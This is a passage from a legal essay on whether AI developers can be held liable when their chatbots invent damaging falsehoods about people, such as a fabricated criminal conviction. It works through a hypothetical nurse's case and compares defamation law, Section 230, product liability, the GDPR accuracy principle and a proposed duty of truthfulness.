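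The harm would be much easier to specify for a rule against inventing criminal convictions, which protects the person falsely said to have one, than for a rule against election disinformation. The election rule needs some account of how a false claim affects voters, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Whether someone has a conviction is also a narrower question than whether a political claim is misleading, although the developer may not have access to the record that would answer it.

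The standard of fault would change as well. Global Partners Digital's *A framework for analysing disinformation laws and policies* (2023) recommends liability only for a person who knew that the information was false and intended harm. That sensibly protects someone who shares a rumour about an election. But if the same standard applied to defamation, no developer would be liable for a fabricated claim it had not seen, which would settle the nurse's case in the developer's favour.

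Finally, the person harmed may not be a user. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation regulation, lists redress for harm and a way for users to report problems among the things developers should provide. The nurse may never have opened an account. Even if she had, she could not use a complaints procedure that required her to log in and find the conversation, because it is in the manager's account.

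### Whether a developer can foresee what the law forbids

A state that legislates against false AI claims about people must first meet the Article 19 test's legality requirement. If developers cannot predict a model's answers, as Salib stresses, it may seem unfair to forbid a sentence they have never seen.

The legality requirement of the Article 19 test concerns whether people can foresee what the law forbids, and a developer can know that without knowing when its product will break the rule. A dairy can understand the ban on selling contaminated milk without knowing which bottle will be contaminated, and a developer can likewise understand a rule against defamation, whose terms courts have long interpreted. In *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court required only that people be able to foresee the consequences of their conduct to a reasonable degree, with legal advice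 if necessary.

Developers can also foresee which kinds of answer are likely to go wrong, such as answers about little-documented people or replies to loaded questions. This is enough to guide testing and design, even if nobody can predict the sentence a model will produce about this nurse.

A harder problem is that a rule about results does not tell the developer what to do. Under strict liability, which does not require fault, the developer knows that it will have to pay for every defamatory falsehood, but it may have no way to avoid them all except by stopping its model from discussing people. That rule is clear, so the objection to it is about proportionality. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer can comply, but it cannot be certain how much testing a court will consider reasonable. Hospitals and car makers face the same uncertainty, but it will be greater for AI developers until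 courts have decided more cases. Legislators could reduce it by specifying what a developer must do after receiving notice of a specific false claim.

Some draft laws would fail the legality requirement. Suppose a statute banned "misleading AI content about individuals" and a chatbot wrote that the nurse "was involved in a theft case". That is literally true, since she reported the theft, but many readers would take her for the thief. Defamation law has rules for deciding what such a sentence implies. Under the new statute, the developer would have to guess whether "misleading" covered the implication, an unflattering choice of facts, or an opinion. The problem would be worse if a ministry decided what was misleading. Global Partners Digital asks whether an independent and impartial judicial authority decides what counts as disinformation, and the same safeguard matters when the claim is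 about a minister.

### Whether protecting reputation supplies the aim

For the nurse, the answer is yes, because the claim affects her reputation in the same way whether a person or a machine produced it.

The aim of protecting reputation does not cover every false statement about a person. If a chatbot wrote that a woman trained in Leeds when she trained in York, the error would not harm her reputation. To justify a restriction, the state would have to rely on another of her rights, perhaps under data protection law.

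Article 19(3) allows a state to restrict expression to protect the reputations of "others", which the UN Human Rights Committee reads as other persons, individually or as members of a community. The Committee also says that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army or the administration. A ministry cannot use this aim to suppress a chatbot's unfavourable account of its work, although its officials can have personal reputations worth protecting.

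A rule's scope must also match its stated aim. A statute that claimed to protect people's reputations but banned all inaccurate AI output would restrict answers about chemistry and medieval history for reasons unrelated to reputation. A rule limited to false and damaging statements of fact about identifiable people avoids that mismatch, and defamation law already contains almost exactly that rule.

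## The view that ordinary defamation law already applies

Eugene Volokh, an American free-speech law professor, thinks courts can hold AI companies liable under existing defamation law. He became interested in the question in March 2023, when, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, he asked ChatGPT about several people in the news. It produced a claim that a public figure, whom Volokh calls R.R., had pleaded guilty to wire fraud, along with an invented Reuters quotation to support it. Further questions produced false accusations of sexual harassment against several law professors. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Volokh works out what people in R.R.'s position could do about such answers under American law.

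### From an answer to a lawsuit

If the clinic manager asks about the nurse and the AI answers with an offence, a date and a prison term, the answer looks like the statement of fact that defamation requires. AI companies warn users about errors, and Volokh thinks they should, but in the blog post *Large Libel Models* he argues that a warning does not end their liability. One reason is that it cannot work as a contractual waiver, because the nurse never accepted the terms of use, though the manager may have.

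Volokh writes in *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* that defamation law has always covered one-to-one communications, even comments on a former employee's job record. He is responding to some people's objection that a chatbot publishes nothing because it answers one user at a time, in words that differ from user to user. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential American summary of case law, requires the defendant to have communicated the statement "intentionally or by a negligent act". This requirement excludes accidents, such as a visitor unexpectedly reading a note in someone's desk, and does not concern whether the defendant knew the statement was false. A developer offers its chatbot to the public to answer questions, so it was no accident that the manager read the answer.

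The remaining element is fault, which Volokh looks for in two places. One is the company's response to a complaint. A model's designers probably won't know that it will accuse R.R. of fraud, but R.R. can tell the company that the quotation appears nowhere and that no record of a prosecution exists. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh argues that a company that then lets the accusation continue acts with knowledge or recklessness, the "actual malice" that even a politician has to prove. He compares the company to the newspaper in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), where nobody at the paper listened to tapes the plaintiff had offered that supported his side.

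Volokh suggests that the company could filter the model's output without retraining it, by checking each finished answer against a table of claims the company knows to be false. He admits that the filter would block some innocent sentences and miss some reworded accusations, but the company would only have to take reasonable steps. He would also require the company to show that such a filter is impossible, and doubts that a company whose model scores near the 90th percentile on the bar exam could do so. If the model accurately reported an allegation made by a credible source, he is inclined not to make the company investigate who is right.

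Volokh also looks for fault in the program's design, which matters more to the nurse because nobody had complained before the manager read the answer. He borrows the product liability test of whether a manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he suggests that a program could verify quotations before printing them, stop using quotation marks, or recheck any answer that accuses someone of misconduct. He had asked ChatGPT for ten American law professors with criminal convictions. It gave him two names and said the first professor had faced plagiarism allegations but had not been convicted. When he asked for more about the allegations, it apologised and said there had been none. If a program can find its own error on a second pass, it could perhaps make that pass before it answers.

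Volokh also noticed that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed hate speech and self-harm but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. These observations concern the software of 2023, and a jury today would hear about different precautions. He concedes that lay judges and juries would struggle to decide which designs are feasible, as they already do with cars, drugs and surgery.

Unlike Salib, Volokh believes that the First Amendment protects AI output as fully as it protects the *New York Times*. He still favours liability, because the *New York Times* is also liable for libel when it is at fault.

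### Misprints, newsstands and walls

None of these steps depends on who composed the sentence, a point Volokh supports with older law. "Errors in what a company communicates can be defamatory", he writes, whether the mistake was made in the words themselves or in building the technology that produced them. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes this passage and supports it with a 1983 Georgia case, *Southern Bell v. Coastal Transmission*. The telephone directory had printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear", and the telephone company faced liability for libel over the printing error.

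The comparison fits some AI errors better than others. A proofreader could have caught the directory's mistake by checking it against the correct original, and an AI summary that garbles a news report about the nurse could be checked the same way. An accusation that arises only from patterns learned in training has no such original, and no staff could read every answer before users do. Volokh would reply that software can do some of the proofreading.

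Other old rules concern people who pass on words they did not write. A bookseller who has no reason to know that a book contains a libel is not liable, but becomes liable by continuing to sell it after someone points the libel out. Several American courts have similarly held property owners liable for leaving a stranger's defamatory message up on their premises after being told about it. A California court did so in 1952, though an Ohio court rejected this view in 1970. Volokh regards these rules as a minimum for AI companies, which, unlike a bookseller, made the system that produces the libel and can alter it.

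Dickinson argues that defamation is based on "culpability and publication, not human authorship", so legislatures do not need to write a special version for AI. The article warns against such legislation by comparing it to elevator law. Judges dealt with early elevator accidents by asking whether the owner had taken reasonable care, the same question they asked about badly kept haystacks. Legislatures then added detailed rules, including a New York law that barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning and required employers to give them seats. Dickinson expects AI statutes to go wrong in similar ways, by locking today's technology into law and letting the largest companies shape the rules. But the history also gives some support to legislation, since the elevator laws set standards for ropes and brakes, which passengers cannot inspect for themselves.

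### Section 230 and text that the company's model composed

An American claimant must also overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. It bars courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information supplied by "another information content provider", meaning anyone else "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of that information. If somebody posts a lie about the nurse on Facebook, she can sue that person but not Facebook's owner, Meta.

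In *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, Volokh argues that Section 230 does not protect a company whose own model composed the false statement, because no other provider supplied it. Courts refuse the immunity to a service that contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, and a model that turns harmless text into an accusation contributes the accusation. The model is still the source of the libel even though it learned its words from other people's writing, just as a person who copied each word of a new libel from a different web page would still have written it. Volokh adds that Section 230 normally leaves the injured person able to sue whoever posted the false statement. If it also protected the developer of the model that composed the statement, the injured person would have nobody to sue.

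The two legislators who wrote the section, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, read it the same way, though their opinion does not bind a court. Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* quotes Cox as saying that when someone challenges content that ChatGPT created, "Section 230 will not be a defense".

The lawyer Jess Miers argued the opposite in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, her main reason is that the output depends "entirely" on the user's instructions, so the user should be responsible for it. This is persuasive when a user types in a lie and asks the model to polish it, but much less persuasive in the nurse's case, because the manager's question contained no accusation.

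### When the output follows a source

The case for immunity is stronger when a model stays close to what someone else has published. Suppose a local website falsely reports that the nurse has a conviction, and a chatbot finds the report and summarises it accurately. The developer has added nothing defamatory, and Volokh concedes that Section 230 may protect it even if the summary uses different words. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google from liability for search-result extracts taken automatically from other people's pages. But if the website had correctly reported a colleague's conviction, and the summary left out the colleague so that the conviction appeared to be the nurse's, the chatbot would have introduced the falsehood and Volokh's argument would apply again.

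A developer might go further and call everything its model writes a "remix" of other people's text. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defence should fail if the claimant proves that the false claim did not exist before the chatbot produced it. That may be very hard to prove. Training data is currently opaque, as Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* notes, and the nurse cannot search data she has never seen. It would be fairer to make the developer produce the source, since the developer is relying on it.

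The closest ruling so far is *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), in which people who had lost money in a share swindle sued Meta over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the swindlers had entered a pitch and Meta's generative AI tool had added text and images. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, reasoning that although Meta's tool would not have produced the language without the swindlers, the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he dismissed a similar suit whose claimants complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 covers verbatim repetition but not newly generated text.

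*Bouck* is a weak precedent. As Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out, the judge assumed the allegations were true and made no findings of fact. The suit did not involve defamation, and in June he dismissed it after all because a federal securities statute barred it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) still described Section 230's application to AI that transforms or summarises content as an "issue of first impression", meaning one courts have yet to decide. In July, a Delaware court had let the activist Robby Starbuck's libel suit against Google proceed, but it put off the novel questions, Claims Journal (2026) reports.

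Appeal courts may take some time to answer these questions. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises an August decision barring companies from immediately appealing a judge's denial of Section 230 protection. A developer in the Ninth Circuit's western states may therefore have to defend the whole case before appealing that denial.

According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Georgia court that decided *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) applied ordinary principles of fault and damages, without any special rule for AI. OpenAI won, but that is consistent with Volokh's view, which is about which law applies, not whether claimants will succeed under it.

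### How the design of a system affects liability

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, had argued early on that no single answer would fit every system. They compared four designs under Section 230:

- A basic model that composes its answers from patterns in its training data would seldom have immunity.
- A system that can only quote other people's pages usually would. An exception is a quotation that misleads, as when a system answers a question about what to do during a seizure with the part of a medical website headed "Do Not Do This".
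- A system that retrieves pages and paraphrases them falls in between, and a court would have to work out how much of the harmful content came from the pages.
- A model trained on examples that the company paid people to write looks more like a company publishing its own speech, which makes immunity less likely.

The third design has become the most important because so many chatbots now search before they answer. It is also the design about which Henderson and colleagues could predict the least.

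Henderson and colleagues also saw that the law might reward the wrong behaviour. A company that passes on a vicious web page word for word may be immune, while one that trains its model to leave out the viciousness may lose its immunity. That training may also serve as evidence that the company knew about the problem. They argue that a good-faith effort to remove false speech should not increase anyone's liability, and find some support in the lesser-known part of Section 230 that protects services that take down objectionable material.

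They agree with Volokh only in part on the central question. They do not think AI companies should be immune, but they doubt that current defamation law would often hold them liable, especially when the claimant is a public figure. They think designing software is unlikely to amount to knowing or reckless falsehood about a particular person. They therefore want to change the law so that courts ignore state of mind and ask whether the company followed standard practices for reducing false statements. Companies that did would not be liable.

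Dickinson, writing three years later, sees no need for such a change because the law already imposes liability for defective design and for ignoring complaints. The practical difference may be small for a private person such as the nurse, since a court would examine the developer's precautions under either approach. A politician, however, would have a much easier case under the approach Henderson and colleagues propose.

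### Users who are told, users who repeat and users who ask for a lie

Suppose the manager reads the false answer and tells the clinic's owner, by email or out loud, that the nurse is a thief. The manager has now published the claim as well. A court can treat this like any other accusation at work and ask what the manager believed and why. Henderson and colleagues note that the chatbot's warning about errors may count against someone who repeats its answer, because they knew it might be wrong. Fuller warns in *Defamation by AI* (2026) that even if courts keep rejecting lawsuits against AI companies, there could be an "explosion" of lawsuits against people who republish what chatbots invent.

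Section 230 complicates this a little because it protects users as well as services. Volokh notes that courts have applied it to people who paste other people's online text into their own posts. If the developer is the content provider of the chatbot's answer, as he argues, someone who posts that answer online word for word might be immune. The immunity would not cover a manager who passed on the accusation in conversation, or anyone who rewrote it.

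A colleague with a grudge might instead ask the chatbot to write a news report about the nurse stealing drugs, and then post it as true. The colleague has then committed libel, using the model only as a writing tool. Henderson and colleagues give four example prompts about a man called Brian Lee. Two request facts, one about Lee in general and the other about what crimes he has committed, so a robbery that the model invents in reply is a false factual assertion. Another asks for a story about a robbery by a person of that name, which the user knows will be fiction. The remaining prompt asks for factual support for the argument that Lee committed a robbery on a particular night. It is ambiguous, because the user may want a story or may believe the accusation.

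Existing rules deal with most of the worry, raised in Techdirt's *OpenAI Sued For Defamation Over ChatGPT 'Hallucination'* (2023), that people could prompt an AI to make a false claim about them and then sue. An answer that only its subject reads is not published, and a friend who requests the false claim as a favour does not think any worse of the subject. Volokh expects people who deliberately get round a company's filters to distrust what they obtain. Miers, quoted in Reason, thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately circumvented them. Responsibility can also be shared. The swindlers in *Bouck* wanted false advertisements, but the judge still thought Meta might be responsible for the part its tool generated.

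People who repeat a falsehood or ask for one are ordinary human speakers, and a court can examine their beliefs and motives. But the manager who asked an honest question, believed the answer and hired someone else told nobody anything about the nurse. If the nurse has a claim in that case, it can only be against the company.

### Whether running the machine amounts to making the statement

That claim depends on the weakest step in the argument, from "the company runs the machine" to "the company made this statement". Salib would say that the developer no more asserts the nurse's guilt than a mother asserts whatever her child says. The bookseller cases do not support this step, because a bookseller is liable for distributing someone else's statement, and only after having reason to know about it. Those cases help a person who has already complained, but the nurse lost her job before she could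 complain.

The developer could also use an argument from copyright law. Some courts have held that when software responds automatically to a request, the user, not the company, has acted. Henderson and colleagues expect courts to reject this argument for chatbots, because building a system to answer prompts is a deliberate act even if nobody at the company decides how to answer a particular prompt.

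Volokh describes the output as the company's indirect attempt to give reliable answers. A newspaper's founder does something similar by hiring reporters and setting up procedures, and the paper is responsible even for stories the founder never saw. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) traces a model's output to human choices about training data, fine-tuning and guardrails, and calls those choices expressive. A company that relies on this description to resist government censorship of its model will find it awkward to tell the nurse that it has nothing to do with the model's words. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* objects to companies choosing when to honour their AI's statements and when to disown them. Stanciuc's *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (2026) reports that a Munich court has treated AI Overviews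 as Google's own words.

Dickinson's simpler answer is that it is enough for the company to have communicated the statement and been at fault, even if it did not make the statement in any deep sense. This seems right about authorship, but it makes fault the difficult question. The draft of the new *Restatement* that Dickinson cites requires fault "with respect to the statement's falsity". A reporter who never rang the court office was careless about one statement, whereas a developer that released a model with no check on criminal accusations was careless about a whole class of statements before the one about the nurse existed.

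Judges accept general carelessness as grounds for liability when the product is a car with bad brakes, and the maker is liable even to a pedestrian it had never heard of. They have been much more reluctant when the product is words. Henderson and colleagues know of one exception, aeronautical charts, and consider it unsettled whether a developer must have been careless about a particular person or only about people in general. If courts require carelessness about a particular person, Volokh's argument from design fails and only his argument from notice remains.

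In *Bouck*, Meta offered the related excuse that software, and no human, had reviewed the advertisements. The judge replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then claim to have had no idea what was going on. Goldman objects that this skips the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. The criticism is fair, because Meta's choice makes it responsible for the review but does not prove that it knew what the software had missed.

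Dickinson accepts that in some accidents nobody will find the fault. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the cause may lie in the code, the training data or an interaction between systems that no one foresaw. One option is to leave the law unchanged and let the victim bear the loss, as happens after many road accidents. The nurse would then recover nothing if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution and its model still invented the conviction. English law accepts the same result for a careful newspaper in order to protect publication on matters of public interest, but that reason does not obviously extend to a private answer about a job applicant.

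## The view that a falsehood without a speaker needs a different kind of law

Volokh and Dickinson assume that the chatbot made a statement about the nurse, and they look for fault in the company that runs it. The American law professor Dan Burk rejected that assumption in "Asemic Defamation, or, the Death of the AI Speaker" (2024). He argued that a language model's text has no meaning of its own, which would leave defamation law with nothing to judge. Grimmelmann's course notes, *AI and Defamation*, call this "the most pungent argument" that AI outputs are not meaningful enough to defame anyone. Burk died in February 2024, according to *Remembering Professor Dan L. Burk* (Parrish, 2025), and so could not answer later critics.

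If Burk is right, the nurse has to look outside defamation law for a remedy. Other scholars reach the same conclusion without relying on his theory of meaning, because they think rules about what a speaker knew or believed are poorly suited to machines. The main alternatives they propose are liability for faulty products, the accuracy rule in European data protection law, and a new duty on developers to keep their models truthful.

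### Why Burk thought the words mean nothing

"Asemic" is a term from semiotics, the study of signs, for marks that look like writing but have only the meaning a reader gives them. Applied to the nurse, Burk's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Words amount to a statement only if someone is using them to convey something.
2. A language model conveys nothing. In a passage that Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, quote, Burk denies that models even try to "fit the truth values of their output to the real world".
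3. Nobody at the developer supplies the missing intention, because nobody there had heard of the nurse.
4. The accusation therefore exists only in the manager's reading of the text, and the developer has stated nothing about her.

*First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024) reports that Burk compared AI output to patterns in clouds and the sound in a seashell. If a cloud formed the word "thief" above the nurse's house, her neighbours could read it, but nobody would have accused her.

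In *Intentionally Unintentional*, David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison build on Burk. They conclude that if a model intends nothing, its output is not speech under the First Amendment, and users have at best a weak right to receive it. But they accept that output may be speech when the developer directs the model to produce a particular result. This exception could matter because many developers now give their models detailed written instructions. A recruitment company that told its model to report applicants' convictions would have chosen the subject of the answer about the nurse, but not the false claim that the nurse had a conviction.

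Philosophers disagree about the first step. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends a conclusion like Burk's against Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue that words can have meaning without a speaker's intention behind them. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because they learned the word from other English speakers and rely on their usage. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model trained on those speakers' text can use the word in the same way. The paper replies that a person who cannot recognise an elm still intends to refer to elms, so the example doesn't show that intention is unnecessary. That seems correct, but it doesn't prove that intention is necessary.

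### Defamation law starts from the reader

A judge need not resolve that dispute, because courts have long judged words by what readers reasonably understand. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had described an invented churchwarden, Artemus Jones, in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. A real barrister of that name sued, and friends testified that they had thought the article was about him. The House of Lords upheld his damages, although the newspaper said it had not meant any real person.

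Burk could answer that the journalist in *Hulton* at least meant to tell a story. The case proves that a publisher need not intend to refer to the claimant, but not that a publisher can be liable when nobody intended anything. The American test that Volokh quotes covers that situation. Its "key inquiry" is whether the words "would reasonably appear to state or imply assertions of objective fact" to an ordinary reader, not a technical expert. A manager who asks about a criminal record and receives an offence, a year and a sentence will take the answer as a factual report. Other scholars have compared chatbots to Ouija boards and to Scrabble tiles pulled from a bag, but companies sell chatbots, unlike Scrabble tiles, as a way of looking up facts.

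The German court that held Google liable for an AI Overview described the text much as Burk does but reached the opposite result. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes its finding that the text was "the result of an algorithm" and did not express anyone's conviction. Binns and Edwards add that it is hard to treat automated output as constitutionally valuable speech while denying that it can damage a reputation. This is a good argument against a developer that makes both claims, but it does not apply to Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, who deny that the output is speech at all.

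An English court once reached a result close to Burk's by different reasoning. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), Google's search results had put the word "scam" next to a training company's name. Eady J held that Google was not a publisher, even after notice, because no human had reviewed the extracts and Google had no simple way to stop the words from recurring. Binns and Edwards now consider this a weak precedent. The Court of Appeal later accepted, in a case about Google's blog-hosting service, that an automated service could become a publisher after notice. An Australian court rejected Eady J's approach because search engines "operate precisely as intended by those who own them".

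Burk's argument about meaning will probably fail in court. His point about intention is stronger in the United States, where claimants must prove fault, than in England, where a libel claimant does not have to prove intention. Grimmelmann replies in *The Defamation Machine* that lawyers needn't adopt philosophers' answers about minds, since they already accept that corporations can commit defamation. The comparison is limited, because when a corporation defames someone, a court can usually find an employee who knew or believed something. There may be no such employee when a model makes up a criminal conviction, which is the practical reason for considering other kinds of law.

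### Liability for a faulty design

According to Jotwell's summary, the American scholar Nina Brown argues that developers will almost never have the intent that defamation law requires. She therefore turns to a product-liability test, which asks what precautions developers should take against a known risk. Volokh uses the same test to establish fault in a libel claim. Replacing defamation law entirely would go further by making the defective product itself the wrong and treating the false sentence as the way it caused harm.

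Under the test Volokh quotes, the nurse would have to show that a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the chatbot was not reasonably safe without it. She would also have to connect the missing precaution to the answer that lost her the job. For example, an expert witness might testify that the developer could have made the chatbot decline questions about private people's convictions unless it had found a court record. The NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You’re a Criminal. Can You Sue?* summarises a law clinic's brief, which adds that the safer design must preserve the product's usefulness. The brief also proposes a second kind of negligence, failing to monitor the model's output after release.

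The developer could defend itself by showing that no better design was feasible at the time, or that the nurse's proposal would have made the chatbot useless. An American jury would normally decide after hearing experts from both sides. This test has no equivalent of the reasonable publication defence, although a jury could count the public's interest in a subject when judging how useful the product is.

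The harder problem is whether the developer owed the nurse any duty of care. Jane Bambauer, who directs a First Amendment project at the University of Florida, examines this question in "Negligent AI Speech: Some Thoughts About Duty". The introduction, which Reason's *Journal of Free Speech Law* reprints, starts from the observation that people have always given each other bad advice and wrong information on a very large scale. The paper illustrates the question with a user who eats a poisonous mushroom because ChatGPT called it safe. The fault might lie with the user for believing the answer or with OpenAI for not making sure it was accurate.

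An American court has already decided a similar case about a book. Two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that a guide described as edible. They sued the publisher for selling a defective product and for failing to check it, according to the Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected both claims, fearing that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. Henderson and colleagues list several similar rulings, though some courts have allowed claims over objective, verifiable facts. They report Bambauer's explanation that publishers have no general duty to strangers to be accurate, or that the error is too remote from the injury.

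Bambauer writes about physical injury, but the point creates a dilemma for the nurse. Defamation is one of the few areas where the law imposes a duty towards strangers, the people one writes about. If she relies on that duty, she faces the fault rules that made defamation awkward. If she sues over a defective product instead, the developer can cite *Winter*, and her position is weaker than that of the mushroom eaters because they had at least used the book.

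Courts might also confine design liability to physical harm. In a post for Reason, Volokh describes the argument that a car crash is worse than a damaged reputation, so the law can tolerate more deterrence of innovation to prevent crashes. *Gertz* allowed private people to sue negligent publishers, but it relied on a judgement about how much such suits would deter speech, and that judgement may differ for software. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes a similar distinction. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. It provides compensation for death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not for damage to reputation.

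Salib argues that AI output is not speech, which would make *Winter* matter less. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the first American court to face the question was "not prepared" to call a model's output speech at that stage, and that the case then settled. Lyons thinks many chatbot outputs are protected. If courts agree, a jury that blames a developer for an answer about the nurse will have to consider the lawful answers that a stricter design would suppress.

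### The accuracy principle in European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) avoids several of these problems because it does not depend on anyone making a statement. It applies to companies that process "personal data", meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Article 5(1)(d) requires the data to be accurate and the company to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to correction, and Article 17 a right to erasure in certain circumstances.

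To use these rights, the nurse would have to show that the information relates to her, that the developer is responsible for processing it, and that it is wrong. She would not have to prove publication, damage to reputation or any state of mind. She could complain to a national data protection authority without paying a lawyer, and could challenge its decision in court. To get compensation, she would have to bring a separate claim and prove her loss.

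The developer could reply that the information is accurate, that it took every reasonable step, or that erasure would interfere with freedom of expression. It could also deny that the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner made a version of this argument in July 2024. On this view, a model holds only fragments of words, such as "Mü" and "ller", and the statistical connections between them. A high probability that "ller" follows "Mü" reflects a pattern in German and isn't information about a woman called Mia Müller.

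Binns and Edwards consider this misleading. Models often treat a whole name as one token and represent it differently depending on the words around it, so "Müller" in a sentence about Mia is represented differently from "Müller" in a sentence about Thomas Müller the footballer. Turning text into numbers does not remove the information about people, just as encrypting a file does not. The phrase "2008 US Presidential Election winner" often comes before "Obama", and this linguistic pattern also reflects a fact about him.

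They would concede that the output refers to nobody if no Mia Müller appears in the training data and the model generates the claim that she is a liar only because "Mia" and "Müller" separately appear near talk of lying. The nurse might face the same objection if she has no online presence. The better answer is that the reply relates to her even if the model held no information about her beforehand, because the manager asked about a particular woman and used the reply to judge her. But in that case the model may contain nothing about her to correct.

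### The complaints against OpenAI

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested these rights in two complaints. The first, in 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. According to Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI answered that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts. That amounted to admitting that it could not do what Article 16 requires. A wrong birthday rarely damages anyone's reputation, so defamation law would have offered no remedy, but the accuracy principle covers such errors too.

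The other complaint came from Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that a court had convicted him of murdering two of his sons and attempting to murder the third, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. Euronews (2025) notes that the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. These details make it hard to argue that the output referred to nobody. They also made the rest more believable. Holmen told the BBC that some people think "there is no smoke without fire" (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

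Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reports that in March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority on Holmen's behalf, alleging that OpenAI had breached the GDPR's accuracy principle. Holmen asked for a fine, which can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover under the GDPR. The fine would go to the state, so it would punish OpenAI without compensating him.

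If Holmen alone saw the answer, there was no publication, so he would have no defamation claim, but he could still complain under the GDPR. This helps anyone who discovers a fabricated statement about themselves before an employer does.

By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT no longer produced the murder story. Heise reports that Noyb attributed the change to the chatbot's new access to internet search. Search can keep a false association out of an answer without removing it from the model, so the change does not show that OpenAI had corrected the data. It is unclear whether regulators had decided either complaint by late 2026.

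A similar dispute began when ChatGPT told people that Alexander Hanff, a privacy specialist, was dead. OpenAI apparently responded with a filter on his name, and he demanded that it delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 altogether. Binns and Edwards doubt that one person's complaint would ever achieve this, but they also think a filter leaves the underlying problem untouched. They describe several remedies between the two:

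- Retraining the model without the offending material works, but it is expensive.
- "Unlearning" tries to remove the influence of particular documents without full retraining, and usually makes the model's other answers worse.
- "Editing" changes a specific association inside the model. In one experiment, researchers moved the Eiffel Tower to another city, and the change held even when the question described the tower without naming it.

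Binns and Edwards wrote in 2024 that research on forgetting and editing was at an early stage and might not scale to large numbers of people. Google received about three million erasure requests for its search engine in the first five years of accepting them. Binns and Edwards suggest ranking requests by severity, which would put the false murder claim about Holmen well ahead of a wrong date of birth. They also expect unlearning to take the least effort for people who appear in only a few documents. That would help the nurse if the model had muddled a report about her, but not if it had invented the conviction from general patterns, because there would be no document to unlearn.

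### Choosing between libel and data protection

A clickbait website attributed to Binns an apparently AI-generated quotation about whether a computer could replace the actor who played Hagrid. It also wrongly called him a professor at Cambridge instead of Oxford. He could sue the website for libel, arguing that being associated with it lowers his reputation. But its owners may be hard to find and have no money, and a judgment against them would not stop a model from producing the quotation again.

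Suing the developer has different drawbacks. Binns and Edwards note that countries disagree about who counts as a publisher, what fault the claimant must prove and which defences apply. These differences make a lawsuit over a new technology uncertain and therefore expensive, especially as the main Western developers are in the United States, where libel is hardest to prove. They also think someone in Binns's position would rather stop the false statement than win small damages. They prefer data protection law for ordinary people because an independent regulator can enforce it.

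This view is convincing for a misquoted professor, but less so for the nurse who lost a job, because an order correcting the model would not restore her salary. She may need libel law to recover the money and data protection law to stop the next clinic from receiving the same answer. The two routes can coexist, but a regulator dealing with millions of model errors might take a long time to reach her complaint.

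### A duty to keep models truthful

Both routes depend on an identifiable person coming forward. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, are concerned with damage that no individual can complain about. They attribute it to "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or bias. One such answer may do little harm, but they expect many to degrade science, education and public knowledge over time. They want the law to make developers reduce careless speech.

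According to Binns and Edwards, Wachter and her colleagues found that EU law largely lacks a general duty of this kind, though they saw some promise in German decisions about Google's autocomplete suggestions. The proposal therefore has no settled list of things to prove. Its logic suggests that a regulator would examine how a developer builds and tests its models, and that nobody would need to show an injury to reputation. The false claim about the nurse would be evidence of a wider failure, and she would not necessarily receive anything.

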